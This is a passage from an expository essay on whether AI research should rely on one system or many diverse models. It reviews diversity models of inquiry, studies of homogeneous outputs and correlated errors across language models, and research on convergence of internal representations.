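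In their 2026 paper, Singer and Garzino Demo write that Hong and Page proved that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on hard enough problems. The 2019 results, which Singer also co-wrote, don't support a claim that strong. A leading AI model is good at many related tasks, so it is more like an expert on the smoother rings than a lucky agent on a random one.

### Zollman's two treatments

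In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different danger: scientists may abandon a good idea too soon. In his model, each scientist gives patients whichever of two treatments currently looks better. Everyone then updates their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If they all give up on the better treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would change their minds.

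A simplified version with six doctors shows how this happens. They know that the old treatment cures 50% of patients. The new one cures either 60% or 40%, and each doctor starts out 80% confident that it is 60%, which is in fact correct. In odds, 80% is 4 to 1. A cure is one and a half times as likely if the better rate is true, and a failure is one and a half times as likely if the worse one is. After s cures and f failures, a doctor's odds are therefore

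4 × 1.5^(s − f)

Each doctor treats ten patients. One doctor is unlucky and cures three, while the other five cure five each. Together they have 28 cures and 32 failures, so s − f is −4 and the odds that the new treatment is better fall to about 0.79. If all six see all the results, they think the new treatment is probably worse, switch to the old one, and never learn that the new one is better. If the new treatment really cures 60% of patients, results this bad or worse happen about one time in forty.

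Suppose instead that the doctors stand in a circle and each hears only from the two next to them. The unlucky doctor and both neighbours give up, but the other three have seen nothing discouraging and carry on. In the next round, these three each cure six of their ten patients. Each of the unlucky doctor's neighbours hears about one of these results, and their odds rise to about 1.8, so they go back to the new treatment. If each of them also cures six out of ten, the unlucky doctor's odds return to 4 a round later.

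In Zollman's simulations, communities that communicated less found the better treatment more often but took longer. If patients are waiting, a faster answer may be worth a slightly lower chance of being right. He also found that stubborn scientists, who start with strong beliefs and need a lot of evidence to change them, could protect a fully connected community from settling on the worse treatment. But combining stubbornness with sparse communication made things worse, because the scientists disagreed for too long. Disagreement helps when it is temporary, and the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy experiment benefited in a similar way.

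Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general the result was in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data per round and treatments of nearly equal quality. On easier problems, communities usually found the right answer however they communicated, and full communication got them there faster. For example, if each of the doctors had treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance of results bad enough to make them all give up after one round would have been less than one in a million.

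Both kinds of model also assume that one option is objectively better. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) points out that, in these models, scientists with the same evidence agree on the value of every approach they have explored. Real scientists may disagree about what makes an approach good. Physicists' disagreement over Bohr's and Bohm's versions of quantum mechanics was partly of this kind. A single AI would have to choose one standard or find a way to use several.

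### Could one system do all the searching?

A defender of monolithic AI can accept all these results and still deny that AI needs separate agents. Hong and Page's agents need a team because each can use only three step lengths. One agent with all twelve would get stuck only where a team that has all twelve between them would. Thompson notes that a program could check all 2,000 points. Checking every option isn't possible for most real problems, but a single system could still try many methods.

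The doctors don't strictly need independence either. A hospital director could require one of the six to keep using the new treatment whatever the results. Evidence about it would then keep coming, and everyone could see all of it. The doctors got stuck because each gave every patient whichever treatment looked better, so the models show that inquiry needs varied search, but not that it needs separate agents.

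Singer and Garzino Demo answer that a model can't fully check itself. If its training data lacked information about a certain chemical reaction, it will generally still lack that information when developers tell it to play devil's advocate. They make a similar objection to "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to only some of their internal parts. Developers train these parts together to reduce the same overall error, so the parts tend to miss the same things.

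But they also describe three ways to make AI agents differ, and only one needs different models. Developers can increase the randomness in a model's answers. They can tell one instance to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist, which Singer and Garzino Demo say brings the benefits of varied methods with a single underlying model. Or they can use models with different training data or designs. The case for different models therefore depends mainly on whether separately built models have different blind spots. Evans and colleagues also weaken that case by describing internal debates in a single reasoning model, which suggests that one set of weights can supply at least some of the disagreement.

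Even if different models are necessary, one company could train and run them all. The pluralists' best argument against a single controller is that it could cancel any project. Singer and Garzino Demo warn that a cautious manager might stop a wild idea before anyone could develop it. In 1960, a single funder who trusted the latest ulcer research could have ended all work on whether bacteria cause ulcers. A single AI controller could avoid this by protecting some projects that it expected to fail, but it would have to keep protecting them even when they looked like a waste of money. With several independent funders, a project can survive one funder's mistake.

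Frequent sharing is risky for a similar reason. Like the six doctors who see all the results, identical copies that constantly pool what they learn can all be misled by one run of bad luck. Developers could avoid this by letting the copies learn separately for a while before they share their findings. The delay would not help on easy problems.

### Do groups only make up for human limits?

Another objection follows from Gietelink Oldenziel's case for fusion. If people work in groups only because of limits that AI may not have, the history of human intelligence doesn't show that every capable system must become capable the way humans did.

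Singer and Garzino Demo reply that none of their three benefits depends on being human. Hard problems have many promising approaches that lead nowhere, and even a very capable system can't reliably identify them in advance. They add that variety should be easier for AI, because different models don't quarrel as people do and can explore many approaches at the same time.

Both sides are partly right. Longer memory and faster reading remove the need for much human specialisation, and they would let one agent use all twelve steps on Hong and Page's ring. They wouldn't prevent the doctors' mistake, which came from having too few patients, and a system that thinks a thousand times faster would still have to wait to find out which patients recover.

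### Collective stupidity and slow evidence

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme says he admires Evans and his colleagues but finds their argument hollow. He writes that groups can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent, and that academic science already gets less for each extra unit of effort. Collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present level of knowledge, he suggests, and collective stupidity may now cancel it out. If so, a society of AI agents trained on our knowledge might soon reach the same limit. Holme claims only that this story is as plausible as the optimistic one, and he thinks people should stop basing arguments on analogies with human society, including his own.

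Some evidence supports his concern about groups. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. How a group is organized also matters. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared people who worked separately with people who each built on the previous person's solution. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity.

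Singer and Garzino Demo accept that groups can fail together. Their example is economists whose models shared the same assumptions and failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis. Their remedy is to reward successful dissent, as scientists do when they give extra credit to those who overturn a consensus. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that having many AI agents isn't enough, because somebody has to design and maintain the institutions that keep them different.

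Another argument is that no learner, alone or in a group, can advance much faster than shared knowledge grows. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in individual brains. He also thought that each discovery makes the next one harder, so science makes roughly steady progress even though it uses exponentially more people and resources.

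*Limits to Learning* makes a related argument that a larger model learns more from the same observations, but with diminishing returns, and that new knowledge requires trial and error in the real world. AlphaGo Zero, an apparent exception, overtook centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days because playing against itself gave it almost unlimited data. By contrast, physicists who once made discoveries with equipment in their back yards now need experiments that cost billions. One commenter on the essay objected that intelligence is also about how fast one learns, so a better learner could get further on the same evidence.

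This limit is tighter in some subjects than in others. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program in seconds, so AI can practise mathematics and programming much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks may take years. The limit doesn't by itself favour plural AI, because it applies to a single system as much as to a community, and a single controller could run thousands of experiments at once. But slow, noisy evidence led the six doctors to give up too early, so medicine is a field where keeping some researchers independent could help most.

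## Do today's AI models give the same answers and make the same mistakes?

Singer and Garzino Demo's case for using several different AI models depends on separately built models having different blind spots. Some researchers test this by asking many models a question with no right answer and measuring how much the replies vary. Others ask questions with right answers and count how often two models choose the same wrong answer. These tests can help show whether AI forms one body of knowledge and opinion, but not whether the models share goals or a controller.

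### Fifty answers from each of 25 models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as for a motto or an advertisement. They gave 100 of these to 25 leading models, and each model answered each request 50 times. Models choose their words partly at random, and the researchers set the randomness high, so the answers could have varied widely.

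To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If we picture each list as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. We calculate it by multiplying the lists number by number, adding the products and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

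Answers from the same model were very alike. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising" when asked to advertise iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page, though both come from one company. Jiang and colleagues reported that the 25 models' metaphors about time formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

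### A fairer baseline

These similarities mean little until we know how similar the answers would be if the models had not converged. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is far too easy to beat. An advertisement for a new religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen share no subject or vocabulary, so any two people answering the same request would score higher.

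Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They took the original answers from 43 of the models and sorted them by idea twice, once with a clustering program and once by having Claude Fable 5 read them. Pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so two answers can score that high without saying the same thing.

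Some of the effect remains. Even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of the original study's pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. The true gap could be larger because the new baseline also consists of AI answers. If all models write in a similar style, even their different ideas would look alike.

Later results contradict the claim that models' metaphors about time form two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write metaphors about time and eleven other topics, and found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. On the original answers about time, one method found 4 clusters, another 5, and a third more than 40. The number evidently depends a lot on the method, but none of them found two. The metaphors themselves are more informative than the cluster counts. Rivers appeared in 80% of the new answers about time and 90% of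 the original ones, while weaving appeared in 14% and 3%. One metaphor was very common and many others were rare. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics, so they made the models look more uniform than they usually are.

Another of the original results is hard to interpret. When Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers to a request, about eight different models had written them. That number would be one if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 if nobody could tell the models apart. The models were therefore partly distinguishable, but neither study shows what number to expect from 25 independent writers.

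A revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* refers more cautiously to "two visually prominent regions" and says that unrelated requests aren't a matched baseline. The main measurement is still supported, since the newer models' answers had an average similarity of 0.805 to other answers from the same model. But neither study compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

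### Are people more varied?

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' answers with human answers from an existing multilingual collection written by volunteers. It used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three human answers. Each of 23 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) answered every request 50 times. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

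Comparing different models with different people is the fairest of these comparisons, because nobody can ask the same person 50 times and get fresh answers. Models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and less alike in Basque. Models that translated better into a language also tended to give less varied answers in it. Weak models' answers varied partly because the smallest models often wrote nonsense in languages other than English.

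Davey and colleagues checked their result on repeated answers from one model by counting shared four-character sequences, which needs no embedding model. The overlap was 0.275 between one model's answers and 0.133 between people's. It barely changed when they cut all answers to 500 characters, which matters because the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers. They didn't report the same checks for the comparison between different models, so the finding that matters most here has less support. Ten of the study's 13 languages are European, and it left out the closed models that most people use.

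In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories, such as trees or condiments, and repeated each question eight times. One-word answers can be compared directly, which is simpler than using embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. The most common answer made up 58% of the total in the median category and at least 80% in 28 categories. When Parikh asked the models simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

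The models also tended to agree on a second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most conventional answers and Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the most unusual ones. 32% of Phi-4's answers came from no other model. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than older ones, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones, so there was no clear trend across the industry.

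For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with those of American students surveyed around 2004. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of the students said "oak". Country was the clearest exception, with two-thirds of the students naming the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers.

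This comparison is also rough. The students listed as many examples as they could, but the comparison uses only their first. They were young people from one country, so a broader sample would probably vary more, which would widen the gap. The 105 models include 16 GPT models, so they don't represent 105 independent developers. And a preference for oaks may be weak evidence of how models judge a tax proposal. The census and the multilingual study have different weaknesses, but both find that models vary less than people.

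### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good students will give many of the same answers in an exam because both know the material. If they also make the same unusual mistakes, a teacher will suspect that they used the same textbook or copied from each other. Likewise, two AI models may agree on right answers only because those answers are true, but when they choose the same wrong answer, there must be some other explanation.

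*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the study tested 349 models. When two of them were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

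Newer tests have found similar patterns. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Fifteen models voting together were right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right about 99% of the time.

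Shared errors have practical consequences. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks another's work, it gives credit for the wrong answers they share. They also simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the result could partly reflect justified agreement rather than shared errors.

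### Do better models agree more?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the set of 71 models, having the same developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy with about 5 points more. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. They compared more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*, and warned that AI systems may overlook one another's failures.

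But models might agree more on errors as they improve even if they aren't becoming more alike. Suppose the official answers to 20 of 1,000 four-option questions are wrong, and two models both give the true answers to those 20, so they are scored as making the same 20 errors. If each model independently gets half of the other 980 wrong and chooses among the wrong options at random, the two will give the same answer to 38% of the questions both are marked wrong on. If each gets only 10% of the 980 wrong, that figure rises to 78%, because most of the questions both are marked wrong on are now the faulty ones. Questions with one very tempting wrong option could have a similar effect.

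*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested the first of these explanations on estimation problems. The errors of 15 small models had correlations of about 0.65 with one another after allowing for extreme cases. An audit flagged possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so faulty answers were not the main cause. This result may not hold for large models on multiple-choice tests, where the few remaining errors are more likely to come from bad questions.

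The difficulty of the questions also can't explain why related models make especially similar mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, used patterns of wrong answers to sort models into a kind of family tree. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same architecture or developer. One pair, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The companies haven't publicly described any direct connection between the models, but an unreported one seems more likely than coincidence.

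### How many independent opinions?

Suppose 25 models each estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. We can think of each model's error as the sum of two parts of equal typical size, one shared by all the models and one independent for each. If we average the 25 estimates, the independent parts mostly cancel, but the shared part remains.

Suppose the variance of one model's error (its average squared size, if the errors average zero) is 1, with half coming from the shared part and half from the individual part. Averaging the 25 models leaves the shared half at 0.5 and cuts the individual half to 0.5/25, or 0.02, for a total of 0.52. Averaging n fully independent models would give a variance of 1/n, so averaging the 25 models reduces the variance as much as averaging 1/0.52, or about 1.9, independent ones.

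*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the general formula. For N models with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which in this case is 25/(1 + 24 × 0.5), or 25/13. More models hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. A thousand models would still be worth less than two independent ones.

A correlation of 0.5 is fairly realistic. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 15 leading models failed on the same questions and found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 on two sets of problems. By the formula, 15 such models are equivalent to 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones, respectively. People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites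 a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier work, so the gap may partly be due to the questions used. Surprising events also push every forecaster's errors in the same direction, whether or not the forecasters think alike.

The average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a standard statistical model based on the average correlation of 0.46 predicted that all 15 models would be wrong on about one question in 900. They were actually all wrong on 16 of 480, or one in 30. These are small numbers, and a mistake in the official answer would make every model look wrong. Even so, the average correlation may not show the whole risk for anyone who relies on agreement between models to catch rare, serious errors.

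### Shared text, fine-tuning or copying?

Models could have become alike at several points in their development. Developers first train a base model to predict text, most of it from the web, and rival companies use much of the same text. They then fine-tune the model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing a document. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that human or AI raters prefer. Developers may also distill other companies' models, which means training their own models on the others' outputs, and this could spread one model's tendencies across the industry.

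Many researchers have blamed the later stages, because raters may reward the same safe answers. We can check this with open models whose developers have published a copy after each stage. Parikh gave the 96 one-word questions to such copies and counted how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models:

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
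| After example conversations | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After preference training | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

Training on example conversations produced the largest change, and preference training added little. Part of that change is just learning to answer, because base models often fail to answer questions at all. Parikh therefore looked directly at the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. These models already ranked the industry's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share, though it did make the favourite more probable in the largest model.

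Fortier, Chen and West (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, using controlled fine-tuning experiments. Training on example conversations could reveal and strengthen a tendency towards similar answers, but couldn't create one. Prompting could also make base models give similarly uniform answers without any fine-tuning. However, Parikh cites a 2026 study by Mingyi Liu that used a different measure and found that the main loss of variety happened during preference training.

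The base-model results point to shared training text as a cause of the similar answers, but models don't simply repeat the text's most frequent words. "Potato" is more common in written English than "carrot", yet "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetables that models named and "potato" less than 1%. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer in each category would have made up about 12% of responses on average, not 63%. Fortier and colleagues suggest that training to predict text may itself produce convergence. To separate this effect from that of the text, researchers would need to train models in the same way on non-overlapping collections of text.

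There is less evidence about distillation between developers. The word "serendipity" is a possible example of machine-written text spreading a habit. OLMo's 32-billion-weight base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but chose it 14% of the time after training on example conversations. These included AI-written conversations with an imitation random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is only a correlation involving one word. The near-identical errors of Text Unicorn and Palmyra are also suspicious, but they don't show which company used what. The best-supported explanation is that models get similar preferences from shared text or the way they learn from it, and fine-tuning then makes them act on those preferences more consistently. The evidence for this comes from open-ended answers, and shared factual errors may have other causes, such as the same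 false claim appearing on many websites or similar internal representations.

### Getting variety back

If fine-tuning mostly hides alternatives that the base model still contains, developers should be able to recover some of them. Later training can affect how varied a model's answers are. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, and V3.2 in only 7. When Parikh asked for the least random answers, the difference shrank. V3.2's later training had mainly made its answers more varied, and had changed its most likely answers less.

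Users can get more variety by changing what they ask. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers became much more varied, as measured by embeddings. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good. Parikh found that models also agree about what is unusual. When 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, they named 12 kinds instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian.

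Asking another company's model also brings some new ideas, but fewer than asking another person would. In the multilingual study, answers from different models were less alike than repeated answers from one model, but more alike than answers from different people.

More varied reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce errors. *Model Capability Dominates* describes an attempt to improve majority voting in a mathematics competition by telling different runs of a model to use different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. The strategies didn't help, and the choice of model mattered much more. Singer and Garzino Demo would expect an improvement, since this approach gives one model several methods.

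## Do different training histories lead to the same internal representations?

Models may give similar answers because they represent the world in similar ways. A representation is the internal pattern of numbers a model uses to encode an input, such as a sentence or a photograph. If separately trained models end up with nearly the same representations, accidents of training matter little, much as inevitabilists think accidents of history matter little in science. But two models with different representations could pass the same tests and still behave differently on untested problems.

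### Comparing two models from the inside

Researchers compare two models' representations by looking at relations between inputs. They give both models the same inputs, find each input's nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many neighbours the two models share. They can't compare the representations number by number, because one model may encode a sentence as 768 numbers and another as 2,560, and the tenth number in one needn't have anything to do with the tenth in the other.

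Suppose one model learned from pictures and another from text, and we list the two nearest neighbours of five animals:

| Animal | Picture model | Text model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | dolphin, tuna | tuna, dolphin | 2 |
| Tuna | dolphin, shark | shark, dolphin | 2 |
| Dolphin | shark, tuna | cow, horse | 0 |
| Cow | horse, tuna | horse, dolphin | 1 |
| Horse | cow, tuna | cow, dolphin | 1 |

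The picture model puts the dolphin with the fish it looks like, while the text model puts it with other mammals. The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so their score is 0.6. A score of 1 would mean every list matched.

However, 0.6 is barely better than chance here. Each animal has only four possible neighbours and each list contains two, so random lists would share half their entries on average. With n inputs and k neighbours each, the chance score is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

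### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a model that learned enough from either might recover the same structure. Huh and colleagues relate this to the view in philosophy of science that science converges on truth.

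Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training methods and training images. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks shared more neighbours with each other than the weak models did. They then compared language models with vision models, using captions and images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images.

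I find the comparison between language and vision more persuasive. Two language models may be alike because they learned from the same web pages, but a model trained only on text and one trained only on images have no training data in common. The two datasets aren't fully independent, though, since people tend to photograph and write about the same things.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions that fit their data.

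They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some training methods push the similarity of two representations towards a quantity called pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. If there is lightning in 1% of scenes, rain in 10% and both in 0.8%, the PMI is ln(0.008/(0.01 × 0.1)), or about 2.1. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same in pictures and in text. With enough data, a picture model and a text model would then learn the same similarities, whatever order they learned them in.

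Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully describe a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also exclude special-purpose systems from their hypothesis, such as programs that predict protein structure, because these may perform well by using shortcuts. The similarity scores between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining difference was noise or something important.

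The paper also mentions a possible cause of similarity that has little to do with reality. Researchers often want AI to resemble human thought, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. Similarity that arises this way could itself be path-dependent, because a different history of computer hardware might have produced models as similar to one another as today's are, but different from them.

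### Translating between models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the hypothesis on embedding models. They tried to translate one model's vectors, or lists of numbers, into another's without examples of matching pairs. This is like working out a dictionary between two languages from two libraries that have no book in common.

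The program, vec2vec, learns from a million passages encoded by one model and a different million encoded by the other. It maps both sets into a common space, and from there into either model's space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the second network can't distinguish. Vec2vec is also trained to bring a vector translated there and back close to its starting point, and to preserve the similarities between vectors.

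The researchers then translated new passages in batches of 8,192. Across pairs drawn from five text models, the correct vector was the closest match to the translation in 82% to 100% of cases. Some pairs were easy because three of the models were built on BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. But vec2vec also worked between models built on different base models, whose untranslated vectors were no more alike than chance.

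Translation worked less well on unfamiliar material. Both training sets came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia passages. On medical records, translation between models with different foundations found the right match in 1% to 60% of cases. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, the range was 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

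If such translation worked between large language models, separately trained models might exchange internal vectors, as Gietelink Oldenziel hopes. They would not need the common starting model that merging usually requires. This is still speculative, because the models in the main tests were far smaller, with fewer than 300 million weights each.

### Do better measurements still show convergence?

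Models can look alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity measures give higher scores to models with longer vectors, even when the vectors are random. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 have 2,304, so larger models have more chances to get a high score by chance. Because larger models usually also perform better, these two effects could make it falsely appear that models become more alike as they improve.

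To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and recalculated the best score each time. They set a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score, s, is above the threshold, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is zero. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.70, or 0.14.

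Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they measured similarity with CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured it by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore shared more nearest neighbours with vision models, but there was little evidence that their overall arrangement of inputs was also more similar. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

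Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think even the agreement on neighbours is coarser than it looks. Among only 1,024 images, a photograph of a car may have few other cars near it, so a vision model and a language model will pick the same ones. With millions of images, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so their matches differ even though both are good.

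When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to include the nearest 1%. The two kinds of model apparently share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, those that did better on reasoning tests were no longer closer to vision models.

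Comparisons among language models are more relevant to rival chatbots. Given the same image captions, six language models from different families ranked the similarities within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This agreement could reflect the structure of the world, but it could also reflect the models' similar training text and designs.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers evidence that design affects similarity. Among language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, it found a CKA similarity of 0.864 when the weights were random and only 0.612 after training, which means training had made the models less alike. The length of the vectors can inflate CKA, so the exact figures need some caution, but researchers who find two trained models similar should check how similar they were before training.

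According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence that representations converge is already overwhelming, but researchers have no agreed account of what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that models may share a statistical model of whatever produces their data, which is a more modest claim than saying they share a representation of reality. If that data comes mostly from the web, accidents in what people wrote could shape every model in the same way.

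### Same data, different lessons

Developers usually begin training with random weights and present the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so changing it gives a model a different training history on the same data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same trained BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

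On an ordinary test, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of versions gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences in which two people swap roles. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The worst version got none of these right and the best got 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

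The training examples probably didn't determine which of two rules a model would learn. It could learn some grammar, or it could learn to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This shortcut works often enough on ordinary examples that models from different training runs could rely on it to very different degrees. The evidence similarly didn't settle the choice between Bohr's and Bohm's versions of quantum mechanics.

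Later work found the same pattern. In studies reviewed by *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023), starting weights and training order contributed about equally to differences between fine-tuned models, and the seed again had a larger effect on unfamiliar kinds of test. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained models to tell whether two shapes were the same, varying only the grouping and order of the training examples between runs. For each of the two most successful combinations of model and training images, most of the five runs did well on all three unfamiliar tests, but one or two did much worse on all of them.

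These were small models with narrow training. By Huh and colleagues' argument, such differences should shrink as models learn more tasks, because more examples rule out more shortcuts. A modern language model, for example, has seen many sentences in which swapping two names changes the meaning. But training a leading model a hundred times to check this would be extremely expensive. No training data covers everything, and the seed should matter most where examples are scarce, as they often are in new research.

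### The same picture from two networks

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

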